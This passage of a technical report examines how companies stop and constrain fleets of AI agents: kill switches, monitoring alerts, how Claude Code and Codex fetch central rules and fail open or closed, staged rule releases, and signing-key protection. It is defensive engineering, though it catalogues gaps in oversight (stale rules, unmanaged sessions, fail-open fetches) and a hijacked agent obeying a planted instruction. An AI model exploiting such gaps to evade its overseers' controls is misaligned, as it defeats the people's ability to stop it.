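The prototype made the expected decision in 32 test cases, each run through two interfaces. It also passed 16 tests that crashed it partway through a change. It made the same 32 decisions when connected to two existing systems whose agents change their own code, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each connection involved a single modified agent, so this shows that the rules can be attached to real systems but not that they keep working in a large, busy fleet. The prototype also doesn't verify who is calling it, and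 a company would have to add that check before it could trust the ledger.

The example company's most likely mistake is to overlook automatic restarts. After the company shuts down an agent, Kubernetes or a similar system may start a new copy from the same image with the same credentials. The revocation therefore has to apply to whatever the company uses to create the agent as well as to the running copy. Resuming a paused agent can also repeat work. *Stop Means Stop* describes a framework that reruns the paused step from its beginning, so a payment made in that step before the pause can go out twice.

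### What Okta and OpenAI can stop, and how quickly

The identity company Okta sells a product for controlling agents, but its kill switch was still manual in June 2026. According to Okta, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger the switch, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for their staff.

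Okta gives no time for the whole process, and it would be hard to give one because it depends on how soon somebody reads the alert, how long the three steps take, and how long the tokens last. With one-hour tokens that nobody revokes, the hijacked agent could make about 72 more payments after the administrator had finished. If other agents get their tokens from the same authorization server, disabling that server would gradually stop them too.

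OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research, including those in training and evaluation. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop the job. OpenAI also designed it to fail closed, so that output stops if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes such controls in a wider plan that also confines models to sandboxes during research.

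The 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene until the model stops producing output, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem. Stopping the output prevents new tool calls, but a command the model has already issued may still be running on another machine. The figure applies to OpenAI's research systems, not to the agents its customers run.

| Control | When the clock starts | When it stops | What can continue afterwards |
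|---|---|---|---|
| Okta's manual switch | No published time | The agent can't get new tokens | Calls with existing tokens |
| OpenAI's Control Room | The decision to intervene | The model's output stops, within 35 seconds | Commands already issued |
| The C0 to C5 monitor | The order | The observation period ends without any effects | Calls through gateways that nobody registered |

If the example company could stop its whole fleet as quickly as OpenAI can stop a research job, the fleet could still make up to 1,400 payment calls in the 35 seconds before it stopped. The single hijacked agent would typically make one at most, and noticing the theft quickly would matter far more than stopping the agent quickly.

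OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the alerts that developers who build on its models can receive when OpenAI's monitoring finds worrying behaviour. If the alert's "request_paused" field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but that "does not confirm that execution stopped or that earlier actions were reversed". The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be finished before anyone raises a concern. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The example company would therefore check the payment provider's list of transfers against its own approved invoices, starting from when the agent read the planted instruction.

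## Device management and the coding agents that companies manage with it

Companies have long used mobile device management (MDM) to send rules and stop orders to laptops and phones that are out of contact much of the time. In MDM, a central server controls the settings of the devices enrolled with it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often run on the same laptops, and both can take their rules from an MDM server. Claude Code can also fetch rules directly from Anthropic, and Codex can fetch them from OpenAI.

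### Enrolment, profiles and queued commands

A device enrols by installing a profile, which is a file of settings. The enrolment profile contains the management server's address and a certificate that identifies the device. Later profiles set rules such as a minimum password length. The operating system applies these rules and stops the user from changing them.

The server can't rely on connecting directly to a laptop, which may be asleep or behind a home router. For Apple devices, it sends a notification with no instructions in it through Apple's push notification service to wake the laptop. The laptop then opens an encrypted connection to the management server and collects the first command in its queue. It runs the command, reports the result and collects the next one, until the queue is empty. This exchange is called a check-in.

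A remote wipe is another command in that queue. An iPhone can carry it out within seconds by destroying the keys to its encrypted storage, but it has to collect the command first. If a thief keeps the device offline, the wipe stays in the queue indefinitely.

### Apple's declarative management

In this older form of MDM, the server has to direct every step. Suppose the example company wants laptops to receive its Wi-Fi credentials only once they have a strong login password. The server sends the password rule, confirms at a later check-in that the laptop complies, and then sends the credentials. A laptop that goes offline halfway through can't get the credentials until it reconnects.

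Apple introduced declarative device management in 2021 to move this work onto the device. The server sends the password rule and the Wi-Fi settings together, along with the condition that connects them. The device checks the condition itself and turns on the Wi-Fi settings when the user chooses a password that meets the rule. The server can also subscribe to facts such as the operating system version, and the device reports when one of them changes instead of waiting for the server to ask.

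An enforcer with a policy bundle works much like a device under declarative management, and neither can follow a decision that the company makes during an outage. Apple left remote wipe as an ordinary command, so declarative management doesn't help with a stolen laptop that stays offline.

### How often Intune hears from a device

Devices enrolled in Microsoft Intune, a widely used MDM product, normally check in about every eight hours, according to Microsoft's documentation. A newly enrolled Windows computer has many settings to collect, so it checks in every three minutes for the first 15 minutes and every 15 minutes for the next two hours. When an administrator changes a rule, Intune also notifies the affected devices immediately, and it tries three more times if a device doesn't respond. A laptop that is switched off gets the change at its next scheduled check-in.

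If the example company's agents ran on laptops and every notification failed, a payment block could take eight hours to reach the last agent. In that time, the fleet could make up to 1,152,000 payment calls, or about 576,000 on average if the check-ins were evenly staggered. This check-in schedule suits rules for disk encryption and password length, which rarely need urgent changes.

Intune also checks whether each device is compliant, meaning that it meets conditions such as having an encrypted disk or a recent operating system. By default, Intune treats a device as noncompliant if it hasn't reported for 30 days, and administrators can set this period anywhere from one to 120 days. A device with no assigned compliance policy counts as compliant unless an administrator changes that default.

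### Refusing access to a device that has gone quiet

Other services can make access depend on whether a device is compliant. Microsoft's login service, Entra, can refuse to issue a token for email, source code or any other connected service unless Intune has marked the device as compliant. This is a form of conditional access, and it works even if a stolen laptop never receives its wipe command, because the company's own services enforce the refusal. Companies should still send the wipe in case the thief connects the laptop, but they can't rely on it.

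Suppose a laptop with a hijacked payment agent stops reporting to Intune but can still reach the payment tool. At one payment every 50 seconds, the agent could make 51,840 payments under the 30-day default before it lost access only because the laptop had stopped reporting. With the period reduced to one day, it could make 1,728. The shorter period would also block employees whose laptops had been off for a weekend, but this would be a minor inconvenience because they would regain access after a check-in on Monday morning.

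Refusing access may not stop a token that Entra has already issued. A token usually lasts between 60 and 90 minutes, long enough for up to 108 more payments unless the payment tool supports the continuous access evaluation described earlier. Refusing access also doesn't remove files from the laptop's disk. Compliance depends on what the device reports about itself, so malicious software with full control of a laptop may be able to send a false report.

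The example company could add its agents' rules to the compliance check. On Windows and Linux, Intune can run a company-supplied script, which could report which policy bundle the enforcer has loaded. A laptop with last month's bundle would then lose access to the payment tool. But a check that runs a few times a day is too slow to confirm an emergency block. To confirm one, the payment tool would have to require a recent heartbeat with every call. This would also cover agents in data centres, which Intune may not manage.

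### Where Claude Code gets its rules

Claude Code's central rules are called managed settings. They can forbid commands, restrict network destinations, limit which tool servers the agent uses and turn on a sandbox, and they override the developer's own settings. According to Anthropic, they can come from four sources, ranked from highest to lowest:

1. Remote settings, which Claude Code fetches from Anthropic or from a gateway that the company runs.
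2. An MDM profile on a Mac, or a part of the Windows registry that only administrators can change.
3. A settings file in a system folder.
4. A part of the Windows registry that the user can change, which Anthropic advises companies to treat as a convenience and not as enforcement.

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose the example company has banned a payment command through an MDM profile, and a different administrator then adds one harmless setting, such as a default model, to the remote settings. The remote source now takes precedence, so the ban stops applying on every laptop that fetches the remote settings. Claude Code displays no warning, although a status command lists the sources it skipped.

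Anthropic has made exceptions for some of the most important restrictions. For example, an administrator can lock the list of permitted network destinations from any of the first three sources, even if a different source supplies the remaining rules. Companies can also merge those three sources. Claude Code then combines their lists, applies the strictest version of each lock, and uses the highest source's value for most other settings. The payment ban would still apply, because merging combines the lists of forbidden commands. It also combines the lists of permitted commands, so Anthropic recommends merging only when administrators control every source.

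Remote settings reach most running sessions within an hour, which is faster than MDM on an eight-hour schedule. An MDM profile is harder for the user to alter because the operating system protects it. A company that has turned on merging can get both benefits by sending permanent restrictions through MDM and urgent ones remotely.

Anthropic's pages of late November 2026 are inconsistent about whether different groups can have different remote rules. On one page, Anthropic describes the settings as uniform across an organisation, but on another it offers separate configurations for each group on its Enterprise plan. An administrator would do well to check this before relying on a special rule for one group, such as a finance team.

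### What Claude Code does when a fetch fails

Claude Code fetches the remote rules at the start of each session. If the developer has just signed in, it waits up to five seconds for them. Otherwise, if there is no saved copy, the session opens while the fetch is still running, so the agent briefly works without the remote rules.

On later starts, Claude Code immediately applies most of the rules it saved last time and fetches new ones in the background. If the fetch fails, it warns the developer and falls back to the saved rules, which may be stale. If nothing is saved, it fails open and continues without remote rules, though any rules from an MDM profile or a local file still apply.

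A company can use the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting to make Claude Code exit unless it can fetch fresh rules at startup. A laptop saves this setting after receiving it, so Claude Code enforces it at the next startup even before fetching anything. A new laptop has nothing saved, so the company has to deliver the setting through MDM or a local file. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement on Team and Enterprise customers, but a recent saved copy of the rules is enough to meet it.

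Claude Code fetches remote settings from the same Anthropic address that normally serves the model. When that address is unreachable, the agent can't use the model anyway, so a strict setting that refuses to start the agent without its remote settings loses little work. The strict setting does real harm only when the model is available and the remote settings are not, for example when Anthropic's settings service alone fails.

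The startup check doesn't protect against an outage that begins later. The hourly refresh fails open even under the strict setting, so an open session keeps running with the rules it has. Claude Code's published behaviour includes nothing like the leases described earlier, so a session left open for weeks needs another control, such as a credential that expires.

### Changes that wait for a person or a restart

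Some changes take effect only at the next start, including a change of default model and the removal of an environment variable, a named value set outside a program for the program to read.

The developer has to approve new hooks and settings that run a program on the laptop, weaken the sandbox or send network traffic through another server. Without this approval step, anyone who took over an administrator's account could run a program on every developer's laptop. If the developer rejects the change, Claude Code exits rather than continue under the old rules.

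How quickly a payment block arrives therefore depends on how the company writes it. A rule that forbids a command needs no approval and arrives within the hour, but a hook that inspects each command doesn't take effect until the developer answers the dialog. The company should also avoid sending the two together, because in an interactive session that can't display the dialog, Claude Code keeps the last approved settings and applies none of the new ones, including the rule.

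When a script or another program starts Claude Code with no person present, no dialog can appear, and the new settings apply for that run without approval. This is convenient for an automated fleet, where somebody would otherwise have to click through 2,000 dialogs. It also removes a safeguard, because a harmful hook from a compromised administrator's account would run on all those machines without anybody seeing it first.

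### Why Claude Code withholds some saved values

If a value in Claude Code's saved copy could interfere with the fetch, Claude Code doesn't apply it until the server has confirmed it for the current session.

When Claude Code requests new settings, it doesn't use the proxy (a server that relays requests) named in its saved settings. If it did, an attacker who had taken over that proxy could block the reply, and Claude Code would keep using the proxy even after the company had removed it from the new settings. For the same reason, Claude Code makes the request without the saved server addresses, security certificates and login credentials.

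A company whose network requires a proxy therefore has to supply the proxy's address another way, such as through MDM. It would have to do this for the first start anyway, because a laptop needs the address before it can reach the server.

Some of the withheld values give the agent extra abilities. Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds for confirmation before connecting to tool servers that the company provides through remote settings, and if confirmation doesn't arrive, the session starts without them. If the company had withdrawn a faulty payment server overnight, a laptop that still had yesterday's list saved would not reconnect to it. However, saved rules that permit commands apply immediately, so some outdated permissions can still apply during an outage.

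### Rules with mistakes in them

Claude Code drops an entry that it can't read, reports the problem and applies the remaining valid entries, whereas OPA rejects a whole faulty bundle.

Dropping an invalid entry could be dangerous if the entry was a restriction, so Anthropic designed Claude Code to interpret many invalid settings restrictively. If an administrator misspells a lock's value, Claude Code treats the lock as on. If it can't read the list of forbidden commands at all, it also ignores the accompanying list of permitted commands, since the company may have permitted them only because the forbidden list limited them.

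No single rule for unreadable values works for every setting, as two exceptions show. Claude Code ignores an unreadable minimum version, so an outdated copy could still start. It also ignores an unreadable instruction to turn off all hooks, because obeying it would switch off the company's own checks.

Claude Code is much stricter when it can't parse an MDM profile or system settings file at all, and won't start even if another source has valid rules. One misplaced bracket in a file that MDM delivers to every laptop could therefore stop Claude Code throughout the company. CoCo Desktop, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, still opens when its rules are malformed or unreadable, but in a restricted mode that denies actions by default, according to Snowflake's *Managed settings*.

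The program's version also affects what a rule does. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox settings could make Claude Code drop almost all of them. Two laptops could have identical rules with the same typing error, and only the one running the newer version would keep its sandbox on. So a report of which rules a laptop has loaded is incomplete unless it also gives the program's version. Companies can require a minimum version, which prevents an old copy from starting but doesn't end a session that is already running.

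### Requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI provides two kinds of central setting for Codex. Requirements are limits that users can't override, such as permitted sandbox modes, forbidden commands and approved tool servers. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session and that Codex restores at the next start. A ban on payments therefore has to be a requirement, because users could change it during a session if it were a default.

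If a user's own setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Central rules can forbid a command or require a person's approval for it, but they can't allow one. When several such rules match, the strictest applies, so a looser rule from one source can't override a ban from another.

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex gives requirements from OpenAI's cloud service the highest priority, followed by those from an MDM profile on a Mac and then those from a system file. It merges them field by field, so if the cloud rules limit the sandbox and the MDM profile limits approvals, both limits apply. The accident described above, in which one harmless remote setting switched off a whole MDM policy, shouldn't happen here. But if two sources set the same field, Codex usually uses only the value from the higher-priority source, and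 an empty list counts as a value.

Codex handles group rules in the cloud differently. If an employee belongs to both the finance and engineering groups, Codex applies only the first matching group's rules and doesn't fill gaps from the second. If the example company put its payment ban only in the finance rules, the ban wouldn't apply to finance developers who matched engineering first. A ban meant for everybody has to appear in every group's rules, or in a lower-priority source that no cloud field overrides.

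Some rules also have to be delivered in two parts. Requirements can make Codex run a hook before each command, but they don't contain the hook's script, which the company has to install through MDM or a similar tool. The requirements can reach a machine hours before the script does.

OpenAI uses all three sources for its own staff. According to OpenAI (2026), cloud requirements, Mac profiles and local files together set a common baseline but let it test different settings on particular teams. Staff must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so their sessions stay under its controls and appear in its logs. Codex can reach approved domains, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

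### The saved copy and running sessions in Codex

Codex saves its cloud requirements in a signed file that expires. In code from March 2026, the file lasted 30 minutes, and Codex renewed it every five minutes while running. At the start of a session, Codex used the file if its signature was valid, it hadn't expired and it belonged to the signed-in user. Otherwise it fetched a new copy.

This signature proves much less than the signature on a policy bundle. Codex creates it on the laptop with a key built into the program, so it shows only that the saved file probably hasn't changed since Codex wrote it. The developers intended it to discourage casual editing, not to stop a determined user.

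The expiry date limits how old the rules can be when a session starts, but not how old they become afterwards. At the end of May 2026, *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026) described a new system for cloud settings as "pull-based and snapshot-oriented". Codex copies the settings when a session starts, and the change added no way to reload them during the session. Changes to an MDM profile also take effect only at the next start. OpenAI tells administrators that new cloud requirements apply "immediately for matching users", but this can be true only of the rules on the server.

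Suppose Codex saved its rules at 8:59 a.m. and the company banned a command at 9:00. A developer who opened Codex at 9:25 could still start with the old rules from the saved file, and if the session lasted eight hours, the command would remain available until 5:25 p.m. Claude Code would normally pick up the same ban within an hour. Until Codex can reload its rules during a session, a company that needs a ban to take effect has to either ask its developers to restart Codex or block the action somewhere else.

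### Whether Codex fails open or closed

Codex's documentation and code contradict each other on what happens when Codex has no valid saved copy of its cloud requirements and can't fetch a new one. In the June 2026 copy of the documentation, OpenAI describes enforcement as "best-effort" and says Codex fails open, continuing without the requirements. In the code from March, Codex tries to fetch them up to five times within 15 seconds for Business and Enterprise accounts, then stops with an error.

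The contradiction probably arose because nobody updated the documentation when the code changed. The first version, dated 30 January 2026, failed open, and the note that accompanied it listed a switch to failing closed as work still to do. *Agent IDE*, a public fork of Codex, preserves that note. The developers had made the switch by March, but the June documentation appears to describe the earlier behaviour. Where the two conflict, the code is better evidence of what the program did.

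It is weaker evidence about Codex as of December, because OpenAI rebuilt this part of the program in May and June, and the new version may handle a failed fetch differently. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.137.0 Stable*, reports that version 0.137 introduced bundles of cloud settings and extended them to education customers. In an August forum post, *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, a user complained that Codex's browser feature had stopped working because it could not verify a policy set by an administrator. This hints at refusal, but the complaint concerns one feature on a personal account, so it doesn't show what happens to a whole session in a company.

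Codex most likely still refuses to start for business customers when it has no saved rules and can't reach the settings service, since its developers planned that behaviour from the beginning and had built it by March. A company should check this before relying on it to enforce a payment ban, and can do so in a few minutes by starting its own version of Codex on a test laptop under those conditions.

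If Codex does refuse to start a session without a valid saved file, nobody can open a new session half an hour into an outage, because every saved copy will have expired. Sessions that are already open keep their rules, as they do in Claude Code. In both products, an outage can therefore block a developer from starting work while an agent that has been running unattended since the day before continues.

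| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it fetches central rules | At the start, then every hour | At the start, unless a valid saved copy exists |
| New rules in a running session | Usually within an hour | After a restart |
| Changes that need the user's approval | Hooks, programs and some network settings | None described |
| Saved rules | Used until a fetch succeeds, with some values withheld | Signed, and valid for 30 minutes |
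| Fetch fails, saved rules available | Continues, or exits under the strict setting | Continues until the copy expires |
| Fetch fails, no valid saved rules | Continues without remote rules, or exits under the strict setting | Exits according to the code, continues according to the documentation |
| Several sources of rules | The highest source wins, or a merge if the company chooses it | Merged field by field |

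### Sessions that company rules do not reach

Anthropic describes its server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The program on the laptop enforces them, and if the user's company doesn't manage the laptop, the user has considerable control over that program. For stronger enforcement, Anthropic recommends delivering the settings to enrolled devices through MDM.

Even cooperative users can work outside the rules, because each source of settings covers only some sessions. A laptop's MDM profile doesn't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's machines, so those sessions need remote settings. Remote settings from Anthropic's console don't reach sessions that get the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, though a company can run its own gateway to supply rules to them. Cowork, a separate Anthropic product built on Claude Code, doesn't fetch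 the console's settings. An automated job that uses a credential from a different account follows that account's rules.

OpenAI's *Admin Setup* makes a similar distinction for Codex between local use, in which the agent runs in a sandbox on the developer's computer, and cloud use. A Mac profile or a system file on the laptop can govern only local use. Administrators can decide who may use each, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart*, a person can have permission to work locally without being able to start cloud tasks. A company that hasn't yet written rules for cloud sessions could leave them switched off. Personal accounts don't receive the company's cloud requirements, which is a good reason to copy OpenAI's practice of tying sign-in to the company workspace.

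These settings don't affect other coding agents that a developer installs later. A company can find those agents only in the records of the services they use. If the example company's code repository shows changes from 340 agent sessions in a day, and Claude Code and Codex reported 310 sessions under company rules, the company needs to explain the other 30. Until it does, the repository can reject the credentials those sessions used, just as a company's email service blocks a laptop that has stopped reporting.

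## Releasing rule changes safely and protecting the signing authority

A delivery system that can activate a payment block on 2,000 enforcers within 20 seconds can spread a faulty rule just as quickly. The example company therefore needs to test ordinary changes before they reach the whole fleet, but still be able to send an urgent block immediately. It must also protect the keys that sign the rules, because anyone who can use them can change what every agent may do.

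### Three updates that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. But it released Falcon's detection rules, which change much more often, without those stages.

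According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every earlier rule and test accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike published a rule that needed the 21st value. Its validation software approved the rule because the software was built for 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

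CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices went down, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file didn't repair the crashed devices, since they couldn't download a correction. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

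Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how a policy change crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its usage limits. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check to the program and released the code region by region. The code had a fault, but it ran only if a policy used the new check, and none did yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

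Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and turned off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their database.

Cloudflare's servers use a file of traits to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the company sent it to every server. On 18 November 2025, a change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software failed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

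Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, so for a while good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers at first suspected an attack. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after the engineers sent out an earlier version of the file.

| Company | Released in stages | Released everywhere at once | Time to recover | Main remedy |
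|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | The Falcon program | Detection rules | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days to reach about 99% of installations | A trial group, then wider groups, with customers choosing when and where to update |
| Google | The code for the new check | The policy that used it | 40 minutes to turn off the check, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | Copying policy data in steps, with time to find faults |
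| Cloudflare | The database change | The file built from the database | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six for everything | Gradual release of settings, with automatic reversal |

All three companies were more careful with code than with the data it read, and a policy bundle is that kind of data. Because these failures are famous, they don't show how often fast releases go wrong. Cloudflare generated 288 files a day on its schedule and had not had an outage this serious since 2019. But when every machine receives each file within moments, one bad file is enough to cause an outage across the fleet.

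Google also plans to make Service Control fail open, so that requests continue when a check fails. Failing open is reasonable for usage limits, because the likely result is some excess use, but it would be a bad choice for an enforcer that controls payments.

### A release in six steps

The example company can put each ordinary rule change through these steps:

1. Validate the bundle. Software checks that it is well formed and within set limits. Microsoft's proposal 0029, for example, would allow at most 1,024 rules in a policy. The company should also load the bundle into every version of the enforcer that the fleet runs, because CrowdStrike's validator relied on a description of Falcon that turned out to be wrong.
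2. Replay past decisions. The company runs recorded tool calls through the old and new rules and examines every call on which they disagree.
3. Observe without blocking. Enforcers keep applying the old rules to live calls and record what the new ones would have done.
4. Release to a small share of the fleet, such as 20 agents.
5. Widen the release to 200 agents, then 1,000, then all 2,000. At each stage the company waits to see whether crashes or refusals increase.
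6. Keep the last good version, both at the centre and on each enforcer.

Replay is the best of these steps for finding rare mistakes. The fleet makes about 3.5 million payment calls a day. If a new rule wrongly refuses one payment in 1,000, replaying a day's calls would reveal about 3,500 errors. Twenty agents make only 720 payments in half an hour, so the chance that they encounter even one such error is

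1 − 0.999^720 ≈ 51%

But recorded calls show only what agents attempted under the old rules. An agent that is refused under a new rule may split a payment in two or look for another tool, and the company can't observe this until it starts enforcing the rule. The trial group also tests the enforcers, so if the new rules make them crash, 20 agents stop instead of 2,000.

The trial group should include every version of the enforcer. In November 2025, Cloudflare's newer server software returned errors, while the older software kept running but gave wrong bot scores. In another outage that December, only the older software failed. A trial on only one version would have missed the errors in one of these two cases.

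Staged releases don't have to take long if software monitors them. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which packages a change to settings, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if the servers' health declines. For one service, the company updates non-paying customers first, and it started more than 50 releases of that service in one week. The example company could likewise start with the agents whose work matters least, but those agents may never make a payment, in which case they would not test a payment rule.

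Some products skip these steps unless the customer asks for them. According to Styra's *Bundle Registry*, any change to a rule or a data source creates a new bundle by default and sends it to every relevant enforcer immediately. Customers can require approval instead, and can limit that requirement to rules so that data updates still go out automatically. Exempting data is convenient for a supplier list that changes all day, but it would also let through a fault like Cloudflare's, so the company should at least reject a list that has suddenly doubled in size or lost most of its entries.

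### The emergency path

Staged release is far too slow for an urgent payment block. Suppose the company waits half an hour at each of the first three stages. Each agent makes 0.02 payment calls a second, so the agents still without the block make

(1,980 + 1,800 + 1,000) × 0.02 × 1,800 = 172,080 payment calls

Sending the block to everyone, with polling every 10 to 20 seconds, would let through about 310 misdirected payments on average. At the $500 per payment assumed earlier, the staged release would cost $86 million.

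The company therefore needs a fast path that skips most of the steps, and it should limit that path to removing permissions. If A is the set of actions that the ordinary rules permit, D the set they refuse and E the set of emergency refusals, the agents may perform

A − (D ∪ E)

Adding to E can make this set smaller but never larger, so a hurried administrator who makes a mistake, or a thief who steals the fast-path key, can stop payments but cannot authorise one. If the fast path could also grant permissions, the thief could send the whole fleet a rule that nobody had tested or reviewed.

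Under 0029, the company could create a separate emergency publisher and use the trust root, the enforcer's list of accepted publishers, to let that publisher write refusals but not permissions. The company would also need a way to load emergency bundles without first delivering a new lockfile to each machine.

Removing permissions can also cause harm. Cloudflare's older servers gave every request a bot score of zero during the November outage, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away real visitors. Cloudflare (2026) traced another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change meant to automate the removal of customers' address ranges from one of its services. That change was part of the work to make releases safer. In the example fleet, an emergency rule that blocked all network connections would also stop agents from cancelling leaked passwords.

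If the payment block turns out to be a mistake, lifting it through the same stages would mean refusing another 172,080 legitimate payments. At ten cents per delayed payment, this would cost about $17,000. The loss is small next to $86 million but mostly avoidable, because lifting the block only restores rules that the company has already tested and used. The company could let one person impose an emergency refusal and require two people to lift it quickly. Neither power should include writing new permissions.

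The fast path can also fail. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a firewall change to protect customers from a newly disclosed software flaw. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this caused a 25-minute outage for customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for an emergency switch that had worked many times before. But they had never used it on a rule that calls another set of rules, and the code for that case had contained a mistake for years.

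The example company should therefore practise emergency blocks on every kind of rule it uses, for instance by blocking a dummy tool. It could also send a real block to 20 enforcers first, wait ten seconds, and send it to the rest unless those 20 stop responding. The pause would let through about 400 more payment calls. It would probably catch a fault that crashes enforcers as soon as they receive the block, but not one that depends on an unusual request.

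The people who run the fast path also need tools that work during an outage. Google posted its first public report about an hour late because the outage had taken down its status page, and some customers lost their own monitoring. In November, many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings. Cloudflare has since created backup ways for its staff to reach 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. The example company's emergency console should therefore not depend on the gateways it controls.

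### Returning to earlier rules

Suppose version 1.4.0 of the payment rules wrongly refuses domestic suppliers, and the company wants version 1.3.0 back. Enforcers that protect against rollback will reject the old bundle, because they can't distinguish the company's decision from an attack. Styra offers a button that returns enforcers to the previous bundle. The button works with OPA only because OPA doesn't protect against rollback.

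The company can keep the protection by reissuing the old rules under a new version number. It copies the rules from 1.3.0 into version 1.4.1, then signs and publishes the new bundle. Enforcers accept it because its number is higher, and an attacker can't make such a bundle without the signing key. The specification for TUF, the secure update framework described earlier, works similarly. The publisher raises the version number of the signed file list at every update, but the list can point to an older bundle again.

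Reissuing an old version of the rules may remove a restriction that the company has added since. If the company blocked payments in version 1.4.0 and then reissued 1.3.0, payments would resume. Keeping emergency refusals in a separate bundle avoids this, because reissuing the ordinary rules leaves that bundle unchanged.

Preparing the reissue in advance would save time. Cloudflare's engineers were confident by 13:37 that the bot file was causing the November outage, but they didn't have a correct file in place worldwide until 14:30. The example company could sign version 1.4.1 at the same time as 1.4.0 and keep it in reserve. But anyone who stole the reserve copy could use it to undo 1.4.0, so the company should not prepare one when the new version closes a dangerous gap. Once 1.4.0 has proved sound, the company can republish its rules as 1.4.2, and enforcers that have loaded 1.4.2 will reject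 the reserve copy.

### When someone steals or misuses a signing key

A thief with the company's main signing key could publish a bundle that permits payments to any account. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins at Linux distributors around August 2008. In the one at Fedora, an attacker reached the server that held the passphrase-protected signing key. Fedora sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, so an attacker who had obtained the old key could have sent them a false replacement in the same way.

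Special hardware can prevent the theft of a signing key, but not its misuse by someone who controls what it signs. At Red Hat, such hardware kept the key from being copied, but an attacker still got the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat had no secure way to make users' machines stop trusting those versions.

Samuel and colleagues designed TUF so that a publisher could survive losing some of its keys. The table lists TUF's main protections, along with the recovery keys and public log in 0029.

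| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Offline root keys | Someone who breaks into a server can't appoint new signers | Staff have to retrieve the keys before they can replace a stolen one |
| Several required signers | One stolen key or dishonest employee can't publish rules | Nothing goes out until enough signers respond |
| Narrow roles | A key for one task can't sign anything else | The person on duty may hold the wrong key |
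| Recovery keys | Losing the main key doesn't leave the company unable to revoke bundles | Staff have another key to find and protect |
| Public log | A thief can't use a forged bundle in secret | Enforcers refuse a block until the log has recorded it |

Giving each signing key a narrow role limits the damage from one theft. To install malicious files through TUF, a thief needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys together, or enough of the root keys. If a company keeps the timestamp and snapshot keys on the same online server, one break-in may expose both, leaving the thief needing only the targets key.

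Requiring several signers need not be slower than relying on one if there are spare signers. Suppose each of three people answers a call at night 80% of the time. A rule change can then go out 80% of the time if it needs one particular person's signature, about 90% if it needs any two of the three, and 51% if it needs all three. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is about 0.03%. This assumes the thefts are independent, but one successful attack on software that all three people use could expose every key.

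Waiting for a second signature costs money when payments are going astray. If that signer takes ten minutes, the fleet makes 24,000 payment calls in the meantime. The company can accept one signature for emergency refusals, because the key that signs them can't grant anything, and require two for all other rules. It would have to enforce the second signature itself, because 0029 requires only one per bundle.

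Replacing a stolen key in TUF requires a new root file. Enough holders of the old root keys must sign it, and if the root keys themselves change, enough holders of the new ones must sign it too. An enforcer that has missed several replacements downloads each root file in turn, so it can check every key change it missed. If a thief has enough root keys to sign a root file, these checks offer no protection, and the company has to deliver new keys by another route. In that case, TUF's specification advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

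A thief can also use rollback protection to block updates by publishing a file with an enormous version number. Enforcers would then reject every genuine update as too old. TUF's clients clear the inflated numbers by deleting their saved timestamp and snapshot files when the root file replaces the keys for either one. An enforcer with a custom version check needs a similar reset that only the root keys should be able to trigger.

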